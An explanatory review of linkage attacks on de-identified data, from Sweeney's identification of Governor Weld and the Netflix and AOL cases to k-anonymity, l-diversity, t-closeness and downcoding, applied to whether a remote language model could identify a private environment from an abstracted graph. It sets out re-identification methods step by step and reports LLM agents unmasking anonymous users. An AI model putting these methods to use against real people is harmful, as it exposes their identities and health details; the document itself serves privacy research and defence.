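# Linkage attacks on de-identified records, and whether a language model can identify a private environment from an abstract description

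## De-identified records, abstract environment descriptions and the question that joins them

A linkage attack puts names back on records by matching the remaining details against other data. Hospitals, statistics offices and companies remove names from their records before sharing them. This often fails to protect people's identities, although most of these organizations thought for decades that it was enough. In the best-known case, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the hospital records of a governor of Massachusetts in data with no names in it.

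The same worry has recently come up with software agents built on language models. These agents often leave the planning to a model on a remote server, and some now send that model an abstract graph of the private files they are working on instead of the files themselves. The graph contains no names either. Could a capable model still work out whose files they are, or what they contain?

### Five patients and a voter list

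A direct identifier, such as a name, phone number or medical record number, identifies one person by itself. A de-identified record has no direct identifiers, but it usually still includes quasi-identifiers, which are attributes such as birth date, sex and postal code that identify nobody alone but can do so in combination. HHS, the US health department, lists eighteen kinds of detail that a hospital can remove to satisfy the federal privacy rule. The list includes direct identifiers, such as names and full-face photographs, and some quasi-identifiers, such as dates more specific than a year and the last two digits of the five-digit postal code (or all five digits where the area covered by the first three has 20,000 people or fewer).

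The attacker also needs auxiliary data, which means whatever the attacker knows or can look up besides the released records. Suppose a hospital releases these five:

| Row | Birth year | Sex | Postal code | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1958 | F | 40213 | Asthma |
| 2 | 1958 | F | 40213 | Asthma |
| 3 | 1971 | M | 40213 | Diabetes |
| 4 | 1984 | F | 40217 | Broken wrist |
| 5 | 2011 | M | 40217 | Epilepsy |

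And suppose the attacker has bought the voter list for the same two postal codes:

| Name | Birth year | Sex | Postal code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Adler | 1958 | F | 40213 |
| Joan Pryce | 1958 | F | 40213 |
| Martin Okafor | 1971 | M | 40213 |
| Peter Lund | 1962 | M | 40217 |
| Dana Whitlock | 1984 | F | 40217 |
| Helen Voss | 1984 | F | 40217 |

Start with row 3. Only one man on the voter list was born in 1971 and lives in 40213, so Martin Okafor has diabetes. (This assumes the list covers every adult in the district. An unregistered neighbour of the same age would spoil it.)

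Row 4 is also unique among the patients, but it matches two voters, Dana Whitlock and Helen Voss, so the attacker can only guess between them, with an even chance of being right. Row 5 belongs to a boy of about fifteen, who is not on any voter list. Rows 1 and 2 both match Ruth Adler and Joan Pryce, and nothing in either table shows which row is whose. But both rows have the same diagnosis, so the attacker still learns that both women have asthma.

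The harvest is one name, plus a diagnosis for two women whose records the attacker never told apart.

HHS sets out three conditions for a linkage like this. The released data must be distinguishing, there must be a naming source such as the voter list, and there must be some way to relate the two. Here the three shared columns relate them, and without those columns the attacker would be assigning names at random. The attack works better when the shared columns are more detailed. By the estimates HHS cites, the combination of birth year, sex and three-digit postal code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents, while the combination of full birth date, sex and five-digit code is unique for more than half. HHS also notes that the voter list is free in North Carolina but costs over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same hospital table is safer in Wisconsin.

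The hospital controls only its own table. *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of medical test results released with the room and time of each visit. The results look harmless, but anyone with a second list of rooms, times and names could match them to patients. Because nobody can know whether such a list exists, the guide avoids the word "anonymization", which suggests that the data can no longer be re-identified.

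### Keeping score

Rows 1 and 2 form an equivalence class, a set of records that look the same on everything disclosed that could identify them. Its size, written k, is 2. The other three rows are each in a class of one. A table is k-anonymous when every record shares its quasi-identifier values with at least k−1 others. In Garfinkel and colleagues' example, a table with birth year and state as its quasi-identifiers has k = 4 if at least four records share each combination that occurs. An attacker with no other information has a one in k chance of picking the right record from a class of size k. The hospital could make its table 2-anonymous by deleting rows 3, 4 and 5, but the two remaining rows would still reveal the asthma.

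The candidate pool is the set of people or things the attacker starts with. In the example, the pool is the six voters, and the quasi-identifiers in row 4 narrow it to two. As Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, pool size matters when comparing attacks, because a random guess between two candidates is right half the time, while picking the right person out of 10,000 takes a far stronger attack. It also matters whether the pool contains the target. The boy in row 5 is not on the voter list, so the correct response is to name no one, which researchers call an abstention.

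Precision and recall measure how well an attack went. Precision is the share of the attacker's named identifications that are right, and recall is the share of all targets that the attacker correctly identifies. If the attacker correctly names Okafor for row 3, wrongly names Helen Voss for row 4, and abstains on the rest, precision is 50% because one of the two names is right, and recall is 20% because one of the five patients has been identified. If the attacker had also abstained on row 4, precision would have been 100% and recall still 20%.

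Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts and had an agent search the web for the person. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on 86 (the counts come to one short of the total), for a precision of 90% and a recall of 67%. Recall would probably be lower for other users, since people who link to their own LinkedIn pages are making little effort to stay anonymous, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this.

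### From files to a graph

In many AI agents, a large model on a company's servers reads about the task and makes a plan, and a program on the user's machine carries it out. The program therefore sends the user's source code, file names and settings to the server as part of the prompt. The usual safeguard is a sandbox, which limits what the agent can access but not what the remote model reads inside the permitted folder.

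Each way around this has a drawback. A filter can delete recognisable secrets before the text leaves the machine, but it misses those that don't fit its patterns and leaves the project's structure exposed. A model small enough to run locally sends nothing out, but it plans less well than a larger one. Special hardware can shield the data from the server's operator during the computation, but the model still receives all of it.

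Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PLANTWIN*, propose sending less in the first place. Their premise is that a planner mostly needs to know what kinds of things are present, how they depend on one another and what one can do with them. It seldom needs to know what is written inside. In their example a developer asks an agent to review an authentication module for security problems and compare it with the payment module:

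| On the developer's machine | What the remote model receives |
|---|---|
| `auth_service.py`, with its code and a history of who changed it | Node 1: code file, "authentication module" |
| `payment_handler.py`, likewise | Node 2: code file, "payment module" |
| `.env`, a file of live access keys | Node 3: secret container |
| The payment code reads its keys from `.env` | Edge: node 2 depends on node 3 |

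Yu and colleagues mention a few dependency edges without saying which nodes they connect, so the last row is a guess at a typical edge. Nodes can also carry some other coarse labels. Size is small, medium or large, and the date of the last change becomes "today", "recent" or "stale". No field accepts free text, so a file name cannot be included. The remote model can request a security audit of node 1, and the local program runs it on the real file and sends back a result cleaned in the same way.

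We call such a graph an abstracted environment description. It is a kind of de-identified record, with labels and edges in place of the hospital table's birth years and postal codes. The graph above singles out nobody, because many online shops have a payment module that reads keys from a file. But a graph of three hundred nodes could contain a structural fingerprint, a combination of coarse labels and relations rare enough to single out one object or environment.

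*MaskSQL* (Abedini, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to databases. In its example, a doctor wants a remote model to write a query that counts the HIV-positive patients admitted to a hospital. The model needs the database's layout but no patient records. The system replaces table names, column names and values with symbols such as T1 or C3, both in the layout and in the doctor's question. The remote model writes its query in symbols, and the local side translates it back. The server receives the masked tables and columns, the links between them, and the remaining words of the doctor's question.

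### What there is to recover

An attacker could use one of these descriptions to learn the environment's identity, meaning whose it is or which project it belongs to. The attacker could instead want to learn an attribute, such as the sector, the software in use or some sensitive fact, or to recover the raw content that the abstraction removed, such as names, keys and the text of files.

Statisticians distinguish identity disclosure from attribute disclosure. Garfinkel and colleagues add a third kind from the same literature, inferential disclosure, in which a release lets an outsider estimate something about a person more accurately than before. These categories don't include raw content, because a statistical table is itself the content. For a graph, raw content needs a separate category, because success at one of the three does not imply success at another.

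The attacker learned an attribute of the two asthma patients without being able to match either of them to a row. Abedini and colleagues' example starts with an unmasked layout, and the server receives no patient records at all. It still learns that someone keeps HIV results on patients, because the layout contains a table called Patients with a column called `hiv_status`.

A model can also identify an environment without recovering its contents. Even if it recognises the payment graph as belonging to a particular shop, it can't infer the access keys, because they are random strings and nothing in the graph varies with them. If the project is open source, its name is very useful because the rest of the code can then be downloaded, though the keys still can't. A model might also reproduce, nearly word for word, the text behind a node labelled as a standard software licence without identifying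 whose copy it is.

Yu and colleagues analyse these threats separately. They hold that the remote model can rebuild raw content only if the local program lets through labels that are too specific. They concede that the shape of the graph may reveal two attributes, the type of project and the structure of the organisation behind it, and they do not expect to remove that signal entirely. They also consider an attacker who recognises the same object in two sessions and so obtains a longer record but no name.

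They use "identity" to mean only which real file a given node stands for. Matching a node to one of fifteen known files is a very different task from working out which company owns the whole graph, so a high score on the first is weak evidence about the second.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for people, between guessing a writer's city or politics and working out who the writer is. To name someone, the attacker has to narrow the candidates to one and find evidence for that choice.

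### Where the attacker's knowledge comes from

In the hospital example, the auxiliary data was a voter list. The auxiliary data varies a good deal between experiments with language models, and a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what data the experiment used.

Researchers sometimes give the agent both the de-identified records and the information to match against them. Ko and colleagues reran a well-known attack on film ratings released by Netflix. They gave an agent 1,000 anonymous rating histories and a few of one user's ratings, covering between two and eight films, with many of the scores changed by one star and the dates shifted by up to three weeks. The agent had no web access and had to find the history that those ratings came from, which was guaranteed to be among the 1,000.

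In other experiments the agent has to find the auxiliary data by searching. The same researchers gave an agent search histories that AOL released in 2006, one at a time, with access to the open web and no candidate pool. The agent had to infer a rough profile from the queries (a job, a place, some interests), then search professional directories and archived pages until one person fitted. Nobody knows how many of those histories lead to a findable person, so Ko and colleagues could count the identifications they confirmed but could not calculate recall. The Hacker News agent searched the web in much the same way.

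The remaining source is the model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training and can use without search, tools or supplied documents. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had only this knowledge to work with, as they had no web access, tools, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing.

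A model's training data makes it hard to decide what is safe to release. Garfinkel and colleagues advise practitioners to become experts in the public and private datasets that an attacker might use, and a hospital can at least find out what a voter list contains and what it costs. Outsiders cannot do the same for a frontier model because, as Desai and colleagues note, they have no access to its training data. They cannot search it for a given person, let alone for a given company's software. The hospital's attacker also had to buy a list, whereas a remote planner already has its auxiliary data when the graph arrives.

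It is much less clear whether that data includes a naming source for a private environment. Private code is mostly absent from the public record, though it may leave traces, such as an open-source predecessor, a talk by one of its engineers or a job advertisement listing the software a company runs. Yu and colleagues allow for an attacker who knows public repositories and common project templates. To name the environment behind the graph, a model would need to have learned something specific about that environment and be able to connect it to a pattern of labels and edges. Inferring attributes requires much less specific information, because a model that has never encountered a particular online shop can still use what it has learned about how such shops' software tends to look.

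## Attacks on datasets that were really released

### The governor's record

Sweeney identified Governor William Weld in medical records from the Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees. In the 1990s the Commission had records on about 135,000 employees and relatives, with nearly a hundred details for each medical visit. It believed the records were anonymous because they had no names, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. The records still had each patient's birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code.

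*k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) describes how Sweeney picked out the records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, from de-identified insurance data. She bought the voter list of Cambridge, where Weld lived, for twenty dollars. It gave the name, address, birth date, sex and ZIP code of 54,805 voters. Six of them had Weld's birth date, three of those six were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code. An insurance record with the same birth date, sex and ZIP code therefore had to be his, provided that nobody missing from the list shared all three. The record contained his diagnoses and prescriptions.

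### How many people are unique

*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used 1990 census data to estimate how many Americans could be singled out, as Weld was, by ZIP code, birth date and sex. The census tables gave the number of residents of each ZIP code in broad age bands, without birth dates, so Sweeney compared that number with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For the band from 19 to 24, there are 365 × 6 × 2 = 4,380 combinations. If a ZIP code had 4,380 residents or fewer in that band, she counted all of them as likely to be unique. If it had more, she counted none. Over all bands and ZIP codes, this came to 216 million of 248 million people, or 87%. The figure was 53% with the town in place of the ZIP code, and 18% with the county.

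The 87% figure became famous, and US regulators drew on Sweeney's work when they wrote the health privacy rules. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got a lower number. He used tables from the 2000 census that gave the number of men and women of each single year of age in each ZIP code, and he assumed that births fall evenly over the year. Suppose n people in a ZIP code have the same sex and birth year. The chance that a particular one of them shares a birthday with none of the others is

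(364/365)ⁿ⁻¹

because each of the other n − 1 people has to miss that day. Averaged over the country, this gave 63% for 2000, and Golle got 61% for 1990. He could not explain the difference from 87%, because he lacked the details of Sweeney's method, though he suspected that the coarse 1990 tables had something to do with it.

Much of the difference probably comes from the shortcut, which counts everyone as unique when there are no more people than combinations, even though some people may still share one. If 4,380 people were spread at random over 4,380 combinations, only about 37% of them would be unique, yet Sweeney would have counted them all. The shortcut also misses unique residents of crowded ZIP codes, where it counts nobody, but that affects far fewer people. Sweeney has since described 87% as an upper limit.

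Golle also found that 4% of people are unique in their ZIP code when only the month and year of birth are known, and 0.2% when only the year is known. Someone under 50 typically shares their ZIP code, sex and birth year with about 200 people. But with a full birth date, even people who aren't unique are often in a very small group. Birth date, sex and county single out 15% of Americans, and 44% share all three with at most four others.

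### The people missing from the list

Barth-Jones (2012) pointed out in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* that the Cambridge voter list used in the attack covered only about 55% of the city's residents. Some of the missing residents were children, but the list also omitted about 35% of adults. An attacker can't name these people from the list, and any of them could have the same details as a registered voter, so a match that looks unique may be wrong.

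The 2000 census found 174 fifty-year-old men in Weld's ZIP code. Barth-Jones put this number into Golle's formula and got a 62% chance that none of the others had Weld's birthday. With 150 men, which he considered a reasonable minimum, the chance was 66%. He concluded that, based on the voter list alone, there was about a one in three chance that Sweeney had the wrong man.

This calculation looks too pessimistic because it treats all the other men's birthdays as unknown, although the list had already ruled out the registered men. Only an unregistered man could have shared Weld's birthday without Sweeney noticing. If 35% of the fifty-year-olds were unregistered, that leaves about sixty men, and the chance that none of them had the same birthday is about 85%.

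Barth-Jones's stronger argument is that Sweeney didn't need the voter list. In May 1996 Weld collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony, and local television showed it repeatedly. Newspapers reported which hospital he went to, that he had a stress test, and that he went home the next day with a diagnosis of influenza. Anyone with the insurance data could have used those details to find his record. An attacker would also have known from the coverage that Weld had a hospital record to look for, which nobody would know about a voter picked at random.

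Weld was also easier to identify because he was older than the many students in his ZIP code, which is close to Harvard. The ZIP code had about a thousand twenty-year-old men, and only about 6% of them would have shared a birth date with no other man there.

### Matches that somebody checked

Sweeney responded by running more attacks, this time with someone to check the names. *Identifying Participants in the Personal Genome Project by Name* (Sweeney, Abu and Winn, 2013) used profiles from a website where volunteers publish their DNA and medical histories without their names. Of 1,130 profiles, 579 had a full birth date, sex and ZIP code. The researchers bought voter data that they estimated covered 72% of registered voters, and 130 profiles matched exactly one name. The project's staff checked the names and found nine wrong.

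The matches from voter data had a precision of 93% and a recall of 21%. Gaps in the voter data may have prevented many identifications, but they produced few false ones, which is good evidence against Barth-Jones's figure of one chance in three. More names came from DNA files that some volunteers had uploaded with their own names in the file names, and from a commercial public-records website. Of the 241 names found in total, 84% were right, or as many as 97% if a nickname counts as a match.

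Barth-Jones had a point about the press coverage of the governor, but local newspapers also report on ordinary people. For *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* (2013), Sweeney bought a year of the state's hospital records, 648,384 stays, for $50. She then searched that year's newspapers for stories about people in hospital. A typical story described a 61-year-old man's motorcycle crash and gave his name, his town, the date and the hospital. Sweeney looked up each person's ZIP code and month of birth in public records. A program then searched the hospital data for a stay matching those details and the person's sex, hospital, approximate date and kind of injury.

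Of the 81 people in the stories, 35 matched exactly one stay, 21 matched two or more, and 25 matched none. A journalist tried to telephone some of the 35 and reached eight, who all confirmed that the record was theirs. Eight confirmations are too few to rule out errors, because even if a fifth of the matches were wrong, all eight would be right about one time in six. Ten of the 35 records contained something the patient might well have wanted to keep private, such as drug dependency or a venereal disease, although most of these people were in hospital because of a road accident.

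Washington's records included the full ZIP code, the patient's age in months and the month of discharge, which is more detail than HHS's removal list, Safe Harbor, would allow. State hospital databases are exempt from that federal rule. In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues tried the same method on data from Maine and Vermont, which released less detail, and matched 28% and 34% of the people in the news to a single record. When they reduced the data further to imitate Safe Harbor, the figures fell to 3% and 11%.

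Those figures may be inaccurate, because Yoo and colleagues did not contact any patients and assumed that their matches were about as accurate as the Washington matches. The Maine data covered only people admitted to hospital. Some people in the news stories had probably gone home the same day, so any match for them would be false. The Safe Harbor version also kept the home towns of patients from Maine's seven largest places, although Safe Harbor permits nothing smaller than a three-digit ZIP code area.

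Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues ran a more careful test in *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*. They used data from an earlier study, in which researchers had sampled the air and dust in 50 Californian homes and interviewed the residents. One team, which had the names, redacted the data, and a second team without the names tried to identify the residents from it.

The attackers first worked out which community each record came from. The original researchers had published the outdoor levels of fluoranthene, an air pollutant, for the rural homes and the industrial ones, which helped the attackers separate the two groups without error. They then concentrated on Atchison Village, a housing cooperative of 450 homes. They bought its property tax register for $35. The register listed the bedrooms, bathrooms and floor area of each home, and the attackers used a data broker's website to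 find out who had lived at each address.

With exact birth years, which Safe Harbor allows, 11 of the 32 Atchison Village records each led to a single name, and 8 of those names were right. When birth years were grouped into bands of ten or twenty years, a program produced two names, one of which was right. In the other two communities, the attackers named nobody correctly from the banded data.

Eight out of 32 is 25%, far more than earlier tests of Safe Harbor had found. Barth-Jones describes a 2011 test in which a US government team tried to match about 15,000 hospital records to an expensive commercial database. The hospitals confirmed two matches, or 0.013% of the records. That team had only demographic details, while the attackers in California also had the size and layout of people's homes and a much smaller pool of 1,290 candidates in Atchison Village. The 25% is therefore a poor guide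 to hospital data in general, but it shows that data can satisfy Safe Harbor and still identify people.

### Half a million film histories

These attacks all looked for an exact match on a few columns that the attacker had chosen in advance, but the attack on Netflix's data worked differently. For a contest to improve its recommendations, Netflix had released the dated film ratings of about 500,000 subscribers, without their names. The data had no birth dates or postal codes to match, and most of the films had hundreds of ratings or more, so a single rating did little to identify a subscriber. But a subscriber may have rated dozens of films, and hardly anyone else will have rated the same ones. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) found that for the vast majority of subscribers, the release contained no other similar record.

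Suppose an attacker has heard a colleague talk about eight films and remembers the approximate dates and how much the colleague liked each film. The algorithm goes through the release as follows.

1. It gives every record a score. For each of the eight films, a record earns points if it has a similar rating on a similar date, and fewer points the further off they are. A film the colleague never actually rated earns the right record nothing, but doesn't rule it out.
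2. Rare films earn more points. The weight is one divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated the film, so a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000.
3. It compares the best score with the second best. Unless the gap is at least 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores, the algorithm abstains.
4. Otherwise it returns the record with the best score.

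The gap between the best and second-best scores matters because the release covered less than an eighth of Netflix's subscribers, and the colleague might not be among them. If the colleague were missing, some record would still score best, but usually only by a little, since several strangers' records would fit about equally badly. Sweeney had no similar way to detect a false match with the voter list.

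To test the algorithm, Narayanan and Shmatikov took ratings from a subscriber's record, added errors and checked whether they could find the record again. With eight ratings, two of them completely wrong, and dates off by up to 14 days, they could find 99% of records. With two ratings and dates off by up to three days, they could find 68%.

These numbers measure how easily an attacker could find a record, not whether the attacker could put a name to it. To find names, the researchers used the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people review films in public. They compared about fifty IMDb users with the release and found two strong matches. The best-matching record scored 28 standard deviations above the second best in one case and 15 in the other. The matched records seemed to show political views that the users had not revealed on IMDb. Nobody confirmed the two identifications, but gaps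 that large are good evidence because a coincidence would have to involve many films and dates at once.

### The AOL searches

In August 2006, AOL published about 20 million web searches by some 650,000 users for researchers to study, replacing each username with a number. Within days, two *New York Times* reporters traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. The user had searched for landscapers in Lilburn and for several people with the surname Arnold. Arnold confirmed that the searches were hers.

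AOL had removed the usernames, but people search for their relatives, their street and sometimes themselves, so the queries still contained much of what the reporters needed. The rest was ordinary reporting by people who had time to spend on one user. Ko and colleagues' agent, described earlier, has since done this kind of work on the same files.

### Uniqueness on a larger scale

The Netflix result suggests that almost any detailed record of behaviour is unique, and later studies of other data support this. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) examined fifteen months of mobile phone records for 1.5 million people. Each entry gave the hour and the nearest antenna. Four entries chosen at random from a person's record were enough to single out 95% of the people, and making the data coarser did little to prevent this.

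Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, studied how likely it is that someone who is unique in a sample is also unique in the whole population, a problem very close to Barth-Jones's. They fitted a statistical model to the sample to learn how attributes such as age, occupation and marital status are correlated, then used it to estimate how many people in the population would share a given combination. They estimated that fifteen demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset, even a very incomplete one.

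This weakens the argument that releasing only a sample protects people, because with enough attributes, hardly anyone in the sample has a match outside it. To name the person in a record, an attacker would still need a source that correctly lists all fifteen of that person's attributes.

Linkage also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. Suppose an attacker knows only the birthday of one of Weld's 174 fifty-year-old men and guesses at random among the men who share it. The guess will be right about 80% of the time. With ten times as many men, it would be right about 21% of the time, because there are still only 365 possible birthdays. Other attributes are less evenly spread than birthdays, so the drop in accuracy is harder to predict for them.

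Even if an attack nearly always succeeds among a thousand people, that success rate alone isn't enough to tell whether it will work well among a million. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives a formula for how accuracy changes with population size. Researchers can estimate its two parameters from a small experiment, then use them to predict accuracy in a much larger population. The formula applies both to exact matching of the kind Sweeney did and to methods that tolerate errors.

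### Unique, matched and verified

*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011), the first systematic count of such attacks, found fourteen published attacks, some of them on data other than health data. On average the attackers re-identified 26% of records, but the studies were few and mostly small, and the margin of error ran from about 5% to 48%. Only two of the attacks were on data de-identified to an existing standard. One of these was the government test that confirmed two patients in 15,000. As Sweeney and colleagues note, the reviewers set aside eleven of the fourteen as demonstrations by researchers, who did not necessarily know whether their matches were right. The reviewers included the Netflix attack in this group.

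The review came out before the genome, Washington and California studies, so its reassuring result for properly de-identified health data rests on a single attack. But its complaint about unchecked matches still applies to some of the later work:

| Released data | Outside data | Unique in the release | Matched to a name | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone locations | None | 95%, from four points | Not tried | Not tried |
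| Netflix ratings | IMDb reviews | 99%, from eight ratings | 2 of about 50 users | Nobody checked |
| Maine hospital stays | Local news | 54% of records | 69 of 244 people | Nobody checked |
| Washington hospital stays | Local news, public records | Not reported | 35 of 81 people | 8 of the 8 reached |
| Genome profiles | Voter data | Not reported | 130 of 579 profiles | 121 of 130 |
| Atchison Village homes, exact birth year | Tax register, data broker | Not reported | 11 of 32 records | 8 of 11 |

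People often quote figures from the third column as if they came from the last. In Maine, more than half of the hospital records were unique on age, sex, town, hospital and quarter of the year. Yet matching news stories to the records produced a single record for only 28% of the people in the stories, and nobody knows how many of those matches were correct.

To link a unique record to a name, every attack needed outside data suited to the dataset. A voter list, for example, would have been useless against Netflix. Voter lists also differ between states in both price and content. *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule* (Benitez and Malin, 2010) compared the attacks that each state's list allows. According to Barth-Jones's summary, the cost per person identified ranged from nothing to $17,000, and in some states the attack could not work because the voter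 list lacked the necessary columns. A hospital that checked its state's voter list would still have had little reason to consider a property tax register. The earlier tests of Safe Harbor, which considered only demographic details, had also left this out.

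## Disclosure-control theory and what it assumes the attacker knows

In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius set the standard that nobody should be able to use published statistics to learn anything about a person that they could not have learned otherwise. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that useful statistics cannot meet this standard, because there is no limit to what an attacker might already know. The standards that hospitals and statistics offices have used in practice are weaker, and most of them depend on a guess about the attacker's auxiliary data. The oldest assume that the attacker has little more than a voter list.

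### Hiding each patient among three

After her attack on Governor Weld's record, Sweeney proposed k-anonymity as a defence. The usual way to make a table k-anonymous is to replace exact values with coarser ones until every equivalence class has at least k records. Suppose a hospital has nine patients, with Martin Okafor in row 4, and wants k = 3:

| Row | Birth year, sex, postal code | What the hospital releases | Diagnosis |
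|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952, F, 40213 | 1950s, any sex, 402xx | Lung cancer |
| 2 | 1955, M, 40213 | 1950s, any sex, 402xx | Lung cancer |
| 3 | 1958, F, 40217 | 1950s, any sex, 402xx | Lung cancer |
| 4 | 1971, M, 40213 | 1970s, any sex, 402xx | Diabetes |
| 5 | 1974, F, 40217 | 1970s, any sex, 402xx | Ovarian cyst |
| 6 | 1979, F, 40217 | 1970s, any sex, 402xx | Ovarian cyst |
| 7 | 1983, F, 40213 | 1980s, any sex, 402xx | Asthma |
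| 8 | 1984, F, 40217 | 1980s, any sex, 402xx | Broken wrist |
| 9 | 1988, M, 40217 | 1980s, any sex, 402xx | Migraine |

An attacker with a voter list now finds three rows that could be Okafor's and has a one in three chance of picking the right one, provided nothing else the attacker knows favours one row over another (that is, the side-information ratio η is 1).

Rows 1 to 3 are identical, including the diagnosis, so anyone who knows that a neighbour born in the 1950s went to this hospital learns that the neighbour has lung cancer. Researchers call this a homogeneity attack. The two asthma patients in the earlier example were vulnerable to it too.

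The diagnoses in Okafor's class are more varied, but the class doesn't protect him either. An attacker who knows his age, sex and postal code can rule out ovarian cysts, because men do not get them, which leaves only diabetes. The hospital removed sex from the release, but this didn't help because the attacker already knew Okafor's sex.

The hospital also had to decide which columns to coarsen, and it left the diagnosis unchanged because it assumed an attacker would not already know it. But newspapers printed Weld's diagnosis, and in the Netflix data any film rating could serve as a quasi-identifier.

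### Mixing the diagnoses

In 2006 Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed a fix called l-diversity, which in its simplest form requires every equivalence class to contain at least l different values of the sensitive attribute. The hospital can make its table 3-diverse by merging the first two classes into one labelled "born 1950 to 1979", which contains three cases of lung cancer, two ovarian cysts and one case of diabetes.

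Okafor is somewhat safer now. After the attacker rules out the cysts, lung cancer and diabetes remain, and an attacker who counted rows would guess lung cancer and be wrong. But a colleague who sees Okafor run ten kilometres every morning might rule out lung cancer too. A class with l different diagnoses protects someone only from attackers who can rule out at most l − 2 of them. The hospital has to choose l without knowing how many diagnoses an attacker can rule out.

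Even an attacker who can't rule out any diagnosis learns something from the merged class. Half of its patients have lung cancer, compared with a third of the whole table, so finding out that someone is in this class raises the attacker's estimate that they have lung cancer. Ninghui Li and colleagues proposed t-closeness in 2007 to limit such shifts. It requires the mix of diagnoses in each class to be within a distance t of the mix in the whole table.

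If all diagnoses count as equally different from one another, the distance is the total amount by which diagnoses are over-represented in the class. In the merged class, lung cancer is over-represented by 1/6, ovarian cysts by 1/9 and diabetes by 1/18, so the distance is 1/3. In the 1980s class the distance is 2/3. So the table satisfies t-closeness only for a t of 2/3 or more, which is a weak guarantee. With t = 0, every class would have the same mix of diagnoses as the whole table, so nobody could use the data to study how illness varies with age.

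Even with t = 0, an attacker who knows that Okafor is a man could rule out the cysts. t-closeness limits what an attacker can learn from a patient's class, but it doesn't account for what else the attacker knows about the patient. Like its predecessors, it relies on the hospital to pick the right columns. All three methods also assume that the release is the only one of its kind.

### A second release, or none

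That last assumption fails easily. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes an attack that is possible when two organisations independently anonymise data about some of the same people. Suppose Okafor also attends a clinic across town, and the clinic's release puts him in a class of four patients with asthma, diabetes, epilepsy and migraine. The attacker looks up his class in each release and keeps only the diagnoses that appear in both, which leaves diabetes.

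The attacker needs to know that Okafor went to both places, but needs no medical knowledge. If several diagnoses had remained possible, an attacker with no other information would have guessed correctly with probability 1/m, where m is the number of diagnoses. The hospital and the clinic each met their own standard, and neither could have checked the other's release in advance. A similar problem could arise when software agents send a server several graphs of the same files, which is why Yu and colleagues consider an attacker who recognises an object across sessions.

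*Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) describes downcoding attacks, which partly undo the coarsening without needing a second release. They exploit the fact that organisations usually try to coarsen as little as possible, since coarse data is less useful. Suppose a reader of the nine-patient table knows that the hospital coarsened each class only as far as it had to. The hospital would not have removed sex from a class of three women, so each class must contain at least one man. In the 1970s class, two patients have ovarian cysts, so the man must be the patient with diabetes. The reader has recovered a value the hospital deleted, without any data about a particular person.

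Cohen proved that every method of this type is vulnerable to downcoding if it is minimal, as here, and coarsens values along a fixed hierarchy, such as from year to decade. The result covers l-diversity and t-closeness, and it holds even if the hospital treats every column as a quasi-identifier. The proofs use specially constructed data, so they don't show how much an attacker would recover from an ordinary hospital table. But Cohen also re-identified people in a real dataset that experts had prepared under strict privacy regulations.

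He also turned the downcoding attacks into predicate singling-out attacks, in which the attacker finds a description that fits exactly one person in the original data. Researchers had proposed using such attacks to show that a method does not count as anonymisation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

### Why Dalenius's standard is out of reach

Each fix so far covers a little more of what an attacker might know. Dwork and Naor's proof shows why further fixes of this kind can never meet Dalenius's standard.

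They illustrate the problem with an example about heights. Suppose exact heights were private, and a database published the average height of women of each nationality. An attacker has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That is nearly useless on its own, but the attacker can combine it with the database to work out her height. This works even if Gross is not in the database, so removing her record would not protect her.

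The general proof works in the same way. People learn something new from any useful release. If what they learn is the bit string 0110 and someone's secret is 1011, a person who knows both can publish 1101, which has a 1 where the two strings differ and a 0 where they agree. On its own, 1101 reveals nothing about the secret, because any secret could have produced it, but a reader who has the release can compare 1101 with 0110 in the same way and recover 1011.

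Real statistics are more predictable than random bits, and a careful office might add noise to them. Dwork and Naor handle both problems with tools from cryptography. One turns partly predictable answers into almost random bits. Another produces the same bits from two slightly different noisy copies of the answers, so noise doesn't prevent the attack as long as the answers stay roughly right. An attacker with both the hint and the release almost always recovers the secret, provided the database contains one of the right length. An attacker with only the hint is hardly more likely to succeed than one with only the release.

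The proof shows that a damaging hint always exists, but it doesn't show that any real attacker has one. Dwork and Naor call their own attacker "arguably contrived". Milder hints are common, though. For example, a news story might report that a company pays its engineers a fifth more than the industry average, and anyone who later looks up the average can work out what the company pays. The training data of a large language model probably contains many such sentences.

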